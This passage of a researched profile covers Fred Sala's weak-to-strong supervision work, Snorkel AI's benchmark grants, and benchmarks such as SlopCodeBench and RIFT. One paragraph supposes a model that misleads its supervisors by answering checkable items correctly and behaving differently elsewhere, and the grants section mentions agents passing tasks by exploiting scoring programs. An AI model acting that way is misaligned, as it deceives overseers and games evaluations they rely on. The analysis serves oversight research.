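The researchers then built training sets with between 0% and 100% overlapping examples. They kept the total fixed for each dataset, at about 1,150 examples for the Amazon reviews and 663 for PAWS, so that increasing the share of overlap did not add training data.

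The strong model's accuracy generally rose with overlap. When there were too few overlapping examples, or the algorithm detected them too poorly, the strong model did worse than its weak supervisor. In other cases it matched or slightly beat the supervisor, and in the best cases it came close to a strong model trained on correct labels. The team found a similar pattern on nine weak supervision datasets, with Snorkel's label model as the weak model and a small neural network as the strong one.

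Better labels may also explain part of the gain. The algorithm selects overlapping examples partly because the weak model is confident about them, so their labels are probably more accurate. The comparison group includes the hard-only examples, whose labels are the least reliable. Adding overlapping examples could therefore raise accuracy even if the strong model learned no hard patterns.

Experiments on artificial data, where the researchers knew every example's group, help separate the two effects. As they added overlapping examples, most of the improvement over the weak model came on hard-only test examples, as the theory predicts. Adding easy-only examples, whose labels were mostly correct, did not help on those test examples, and neither did adding hard-only examples, because their labels were too noisy. This supports the proposed mechanism, but the experiments on real datasets included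 no equivalent test with easy-only examples alone.

The team also checked whether overlap depends on the model. They detected overlapping examples with a neural network and used them to train XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The trend was similar, so overlap seems to be at least partly a property of the data.

Choosing between data sources worked less consistently. On real data, the team created two sources with detected densities of 0.9 and 0.1 and compared their method with random sampling over 25 rounds. The method improved accuracy on datasets such as the Amazon reviews, but the team doesn't always expect such gains, particularly when overlap is rare or detection is noisy. In a simulation with four sources at densities of 0.2 or less and a fifth at 0.8, the method increasingly chose the fifth and outperformed random sampling.

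### From small models to human supervisors

Shin describes his long-term aim as developing strategies for "supervising superhuman-level intelligence". Overlap density suggests starting by looking for problems that people can judge by familiar means but that also contain the patterns a more capable system needs for problems beyond human judgment. For example, a mathematician might collect problems that have both an elementary solution and one using a new technique.

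Systematic mistakes by the weak supervisor can undermine this plan. In the email example, the filter guessed on the 300 hard-only emails, so its errors canceled out. If instead 240 of them were spam written to avoid suspicious words, and the filter marked all 300 as genuine, the links would match the filter's label in only 330 of the 600 emails with informative links. If all 300 were spam, the links would match in only 270, fewer than half, and would seem to indicate the opposite label. The theorem excludes both cases by assuming that the weak model is wrong on at most half of the hard-only examples.

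Detection can fail for the same reason. A supervisor who is confidently wrong gives no sign that an example is hard, so the algorithm may classify it as easy-only or overlapping. People are often confidently wrong, such as when a false argument is persuasive. The strong model may also learn the supervisor's errors. Shin and colleagues cite work by Seamus Somerstep and others that found this often happens when strong models simply train on a weak model's labels. Using several supervisors helps only if they make different mistakes, and shared mistakes were already a problem for Weaver's language model checkers.

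A model that misleads its supervisors is a more serious problem. It might recognize which answers people can check, get those right, and behave differently on the rest. The labels on overlapping examples would not reveal this, and the labels on hard-only examples are too unreliable to correct it. The theorem's robustness assumption is that the model treats neighboring examples alike, which a misleading model might not do. Shin and colleagues' experiments don't test for this, since they train only simple classifiers on fixed representations.

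Evaluation is also easier in the experiments than it would be in practice. The researchers had correct answers for their test sets, so they could measure whether the strong model had improved on hard-only examples. For problems that no person can judge, they would need another check, such as waiting to see whether a prediction comes true or verifying a proof by computer. They describe their account as a simple version of what is probably a more complex mechanism, and suggest studying several levels of difficulty instead of two.

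### Alignment without an outside supervisor

Adila, Shin, Yijing Zhang and Sala took a different approach in *Is Free Self-Alignment Possible?* (2024), looking for guidance in the model itself. The same four wrote a 2025 preprint, *Alignment, Simplified*, about steering language models with preferences that the models generate. Steering changes a model's internal representations while it runs, without further training, so it is much cheaper than collecting human judgments and fine-tuning a model on them.

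"Alignment" here means bringing a model's answers closer to a set of preferences, which is a narrower goal than keeping a highly capable system under human control. Self-generated preferences can help when a model already represents the better answer but doesn't reliably give it. But there is no independent check on these preferences, so if they are wrong, steering the model with them could move its answers further from what people want.

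## Chief scientist at Snorkel AI: benchmarks, data and public views

Sala was a research scientist at Snorkel AI in May 2021 and its chief scientist by February 2026, when a podcast introduced him by that title. His Snorkel AI profile page, *Fred Sala*, gives no date for the appointment. The page lists his papers through September 2026.

### From labeling software to training data

Researchers from Stanford's AI lab founded Snorkel AI in 2019. Its first product, Snorkel Flow, automated labeling with the statistical methods they had developed there. Fortune (2021) reported that Alexander Ratner, now its chief executive, was then targeting big companies that didn't want contract workers labeling their data by hand. He pointed out that showing records to outsiders could be a privacy risk for a bank.

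In 2025 Snorkel switched from selling labeling software to selling finished datasets, as Deutscher (2026) explained in *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*. It now relies on tens of thousands of experts to write tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The company also supplies simulated workplaces for models to train in, such as a software developer's computer, and rubrics, which list criteria for scoring open-ended answers. When two reviewers score the same answer differently, the rubric is usually inconsistent, so Snorkel uses such cases to improve it.

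In May 2025 Snorkel AI raised $100 million at a valuation of $1.3 billion. In September 2026 it raised $350 million at $3.5 billion, and Ratner said revenue had reached an annual rate of $375 million. According to Deutscher, the company planned to spend the new money on engineers, AI safety initiatives and open benchmarks.

### The evaluation gap

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules used to compare AI systems. In *The Art & Science of Benchmarking Agents*, an invited talk at ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference, Sala argued that the ability to measure AI "has been outpaced by our ability to develop it". He called this gap one of the most important problems in AI and asked for benchmarks that stay useful for longer. The abstract describes the science of benchmarking as the mechanics that make a benchmark rigorous, and the art as the less tangible qualities that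 make it ambitious and lasting.

Before Sala used this sentence, Vincent Sunn Chen, a member of Snorkel's founding team, had used it in February in Snorkel AI's *Closing the Evaluation Gap in Agentic AI* (2026). The company also uses it to introduce its leaderboards.

Chen's post explains the argument in more detail. It concerns agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Chen sees three gaps between benchmarks and real work:

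- Real environments are messier. A company's codebase comes with internal policies, unreliable tools and colleagues who know things that nobody has written down.
- Real work lasts longer. An agent that spends weeks setting up software for a customer may make an early mistake that only shows at launch.
- The results are harder to judge, because no simple test can tell whether a strategy report is good.

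Chen concedes that public benchmarks alone can't close the gap, partly because developers may optimize for the scores, and that companies also need to test agents in the settings where they will use them.

It is hard to test whether measurement has fallen behind development in general, because the two have no common unit. Faults in individual benchmarks are better evidence. AI developers cite Terminal-Bench, which tests agents at a computer's command line, when they launch new models. Its version 2.1 corrected 28 tasks, and version 4.1, released in November 2026, again repaired the programs that check the answers.

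To address the gap, Snorkel runs a funding program called Open Benchmarks Grants. It began in February 2026 with $3 million and six partners, including Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets. On October 7 Snorkel raised the commitment to $30 million. By then the program had more than 25 benchmarks funded or in development. According to Snorkel AI's *Open Benchmarks Grants*, the program offers teams engineering help, computing credits, and experts who write and check data. It also has fellowships for researchers who keep their academic posts, and a "red team" that looks for weaknesses in benchmarks, such as tasks that an agent can pass by exploiting the scoring program.

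Sala and Christopher Ré, his former postdoc supervisor and a co-founder of Snorkel, sit on the six-member steering committee. Snorkel AI (2026) announced the first projects in July. They include OSWorld 2.0, which has 108 long computer tasks, SlopCodeBench, which comes from UW–Madison, and a test Sala co-wrote of whether agents improve with experience.

### Code that gets worse as it grows

Most coding benchmarks give an agent one complete specification and check the result once. Real programs keep changing, and an early shortcut can make later changes harder. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) therefore has agents extend their own code repeatedly. Gabriel Orlanski works at Wisconsin, and the co-authors include Sala, Albarghouthi, Shin, Adila and Roberts. NeurIPS, another major machine learning conference, accepted the paper.

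The benchmark has 36 problems, each with three to eight checkpoints, 196 in total. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files. It then has to add support for two more languages, searches based on code structure, automatic fixes, and finally support for another three languages. An agent that builds Python into every part of the first version will have to rewrite much of it. At each checkpoint the agent gets the new specification and its existing code, but no record of its earlier work, and it never sees the tests. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the design.

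Orlanski and colleagues measure quality in two ways. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. (A function is a named block of code that does one job.) The measure uses cyclomatic complexity, or CC, which is roughly one plus the number of decisions in a function, such as "if" statements. Each function gets a mass:

mass = CC × √(lines of code)

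erosion = mass of functions with CC above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one function with 16 decisions in 100 lines, and two small functions with four decisions in 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 17 × 10 = 170, and each small one has a mass of 5 × 5 = 25. Erosion is 170/220, or about 77%. If the programmer splits the large function into four functions of the same size as the small ones, no function has a CC above 10, so erosion drops to zero.

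The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated. To find wasteful lines, the team wrote 137 rules for patterns such as a variable used only once. If the rules flag 30 lines of a 100-line program, 20 lines are duplicates, and 10 lines are both, verbosity is 40%.

In one clear case of erosion, the main function of a program written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its CC rose from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced a standard tool for reading command-line options with its own loop, which repeated nearly identical code for each of seven options.

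The team tested 15 models. Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.2 Codex date from 2025 and the others from the first months of 2026. These are the results for six of them, with pass rates as a share of all 196 checkpoints:

| Model | All tests passed | All new tests passed | Core tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
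| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% | 23.5% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 51.0% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 28.1% | 0.73 | 0.47 |

No agent passed every checkpoint of any problem. The first column uses a strict standard, because each checkpoint repeats all earlier tests, so one uncorrected mistake causes every later checkpoint to fail. The core tests cover only what the specification states or shows directly, and the better models passed them at about two-thirds of checkpoints.

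Erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%. The team also measured 473 open-source Python projects written mostly by people. These averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, about half the agents' levels or less, and erosion rose in 53% of them. The agents' erosion also grew five times faster per step, but the steps are not equivalent because a checkpoint adds a substantial feature, while a saved change in a mature project may fix a single line.

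The agents' instructions also affected code quality. In the main test, the team told them only to solve the specification. When a prompt listed bad habits to avoid, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21. But it passed all tests at only 9.2% of checkpoints, down from 14.8%, and its code still got worse as the problems went on. With this prompt, only GPT 5.4's code improved from start to finish.

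SlopCodeBench's main weakness is that it shows agents' code becoming more convoluted but doesn't show that this is why they fail. If eroded code is harder to extend, agents with more of it should fail more often at the next checkpoint, but the correlation was practically zero (−0.018). The number of lines of code predicted failure better (−0.212), and it also predicted the cost of the next checkpoint better (0.502, compared with 0.167 for erosion). The damage may take longer than eight checkpoints to appear, or capable agents may cope well with code that people would find hard to maintain.

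Newer models have made little progress on the strictest score. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering*, GPT-6 Astra, from the generation OpenAI launched in September 2026, passed all tests at 32 checkpoints (16.3%), compared with 29 for GPT 5.5. Opus 5.5 reached 74% on the core tests.

### Judging rubrics and libraries

Tests can check code, but reports and advice need rubrics, and a bad rubric gives bad scores. *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026), which Sala co-wrote, sorts rubric failures into eight types. A criterion may be subjective ("the answer is engaging"), bundle several demands so that partial credit is impossible, or require checking facts without supplying them. A rubric may also test the wrong thing or be too strict, leave out a requirement, count one twice, give good and bad answers similar scores, or be easy to game. Three experts applied these types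 to 85 rubrics, and pairs of them agreed on 87% of judgments in the final round. In the sample used for comparison, 87% of machine-written rubrics were subjective, compared with 53% of human-written ones, but the human-written ones were more often misdirected or too strict (63% compared with 20%). The results for automatic detection are less convincing. GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, scored zero at spotting rubrics that are easy to game. It scored 0.86 out of 1 at spotting subjective rubrics, but these were so common that flagging every rubric would probably have scored nearly as well.

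Sala also co-authored LibraryDesignBench, a benchmark in which one agent writes a library of reusable code and three less capable agents write programs with it. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2026 and found that programs written with Opus 5.5's libraries scored 48.9 out of 100 for correctness and simplicity, compared with 46.6 for programs using established human-written libraries and 34.4 for programs using no library.

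### Data, personalization and weak supervision

Sala discussed his broader views in February 2026 on *The Information Bottleneck*, a podcast hosted by Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Allen Roush. The following points come from the hosts' published summary, *Personalization, Data, and the Chaos of Fine-Tuning with Fred Sala* (2026), and use their wording.

According to the summary, the field still undervalues data relative to architecture and computing power, especially the high-quality data used after a model's initial training, which is improving. The hosts report less concern than usual about the web filling up with AI-written text that later models learn from.

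An experiment at Snorkel AI gives some support to the point about data. In November 2026 the company reported training an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 1,105 professional tasks. The model's success rate on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, rose from 31.9% to 40.7% with the architecture unchanged. However, the company credits the expert-built training material as only one of two ingredients. Showing that data is undervalued would also require comparing this gain with what the same money could achieve if spent on architecture or computing.

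The main topic was personalization, or fitting a model to one user. The obvious method is to write the user's preferences into the prompt, but telling a model not to do something often makes it do that thing more, an effect called the "pink elephant problem" in the notes. Another option is to train a small set of additional weights for each user, but even that is probably too expensive with many users. The preferred approach in the notes is steering, the technique that Adila and Sala had studied for alignment. Testing personalization is still an unsolved problem because it requires realistic simulated users.

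The notes also describe weak supervision as "alive and well" inside the data pipelines of modern language models, even if people no longer use the name. Weaver, which combines the votes of many unreliable checkers, fits that description. Another topic was what happens when models surpass the people who produce their training data. The notes don't include Sala's answer, but his work on weak-to-strong generalization addresses part of the question.

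No public statement by Sala on catastrophic risk, regulation or AI timelines was found. His 2021 interview, the ICLR abstract and the podcast notes do not mention these subjects, although the podcast did cover the security risks of personal AI agents. The company's statements should not be taken as his own views. Chen, not Sala, wrote that open benchmarks help to advance AI "safely and responsibly" and should inform public policy.

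### The commercial interest

Sala argues that data and evaluation deserve more attention, and his company sells both. A benchmark on which the best models do badly also suggests what kind of data their developers should buy next. Snorkel AI's job advertisements explicitly link research to sales. The *Research Partnerships Manager* will be in charge of "go-to-market" work for the grants program. The *Research Scientist* will develop benchmarks and datasets with academic partners, then work with the sales side to produce data at scale.

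Disclosure of Sala's ties to Snorkel has been uneven. Snorkel's July 2026 press release about the grants quotes him and identifies him as a committee member and an assistant professor, but not as the company's chief scientist. The program's website does the same, although it identifies Ré as a Snorkel co-founder. The SlopCodeBench paper lists only Sala's university affiliation but acknowledges Snorkel's funding, while the LibraryDesignBench paper lists both of his affiliations.

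The program also funds people who help run it. One grant went to LibraryDesignBench, whose authors include Chen, who leads the program, and Sala and Ludwig Schmidt, who sit on its steering committee. The work may well have deserved the money, but the committee needs a clear rule for handling its own members' projects.

Outsiders can, however, check much of the research. The SlopCodeBench and LibraryDesignBench teams have released their problems and code, so anyone can rerun the tests or change the formulas. Sala and his co-authors also publish results that don't help their case, such as the near-zero correlation between erosion and later failure, or majority vote's strong performance against Snorkel's own label model. But people can't tell from open code whether the program chose the right things to measure. The program had received hundreds of applications by July 2026, and its choices among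 them help decide which abilities AI developers will compete on.
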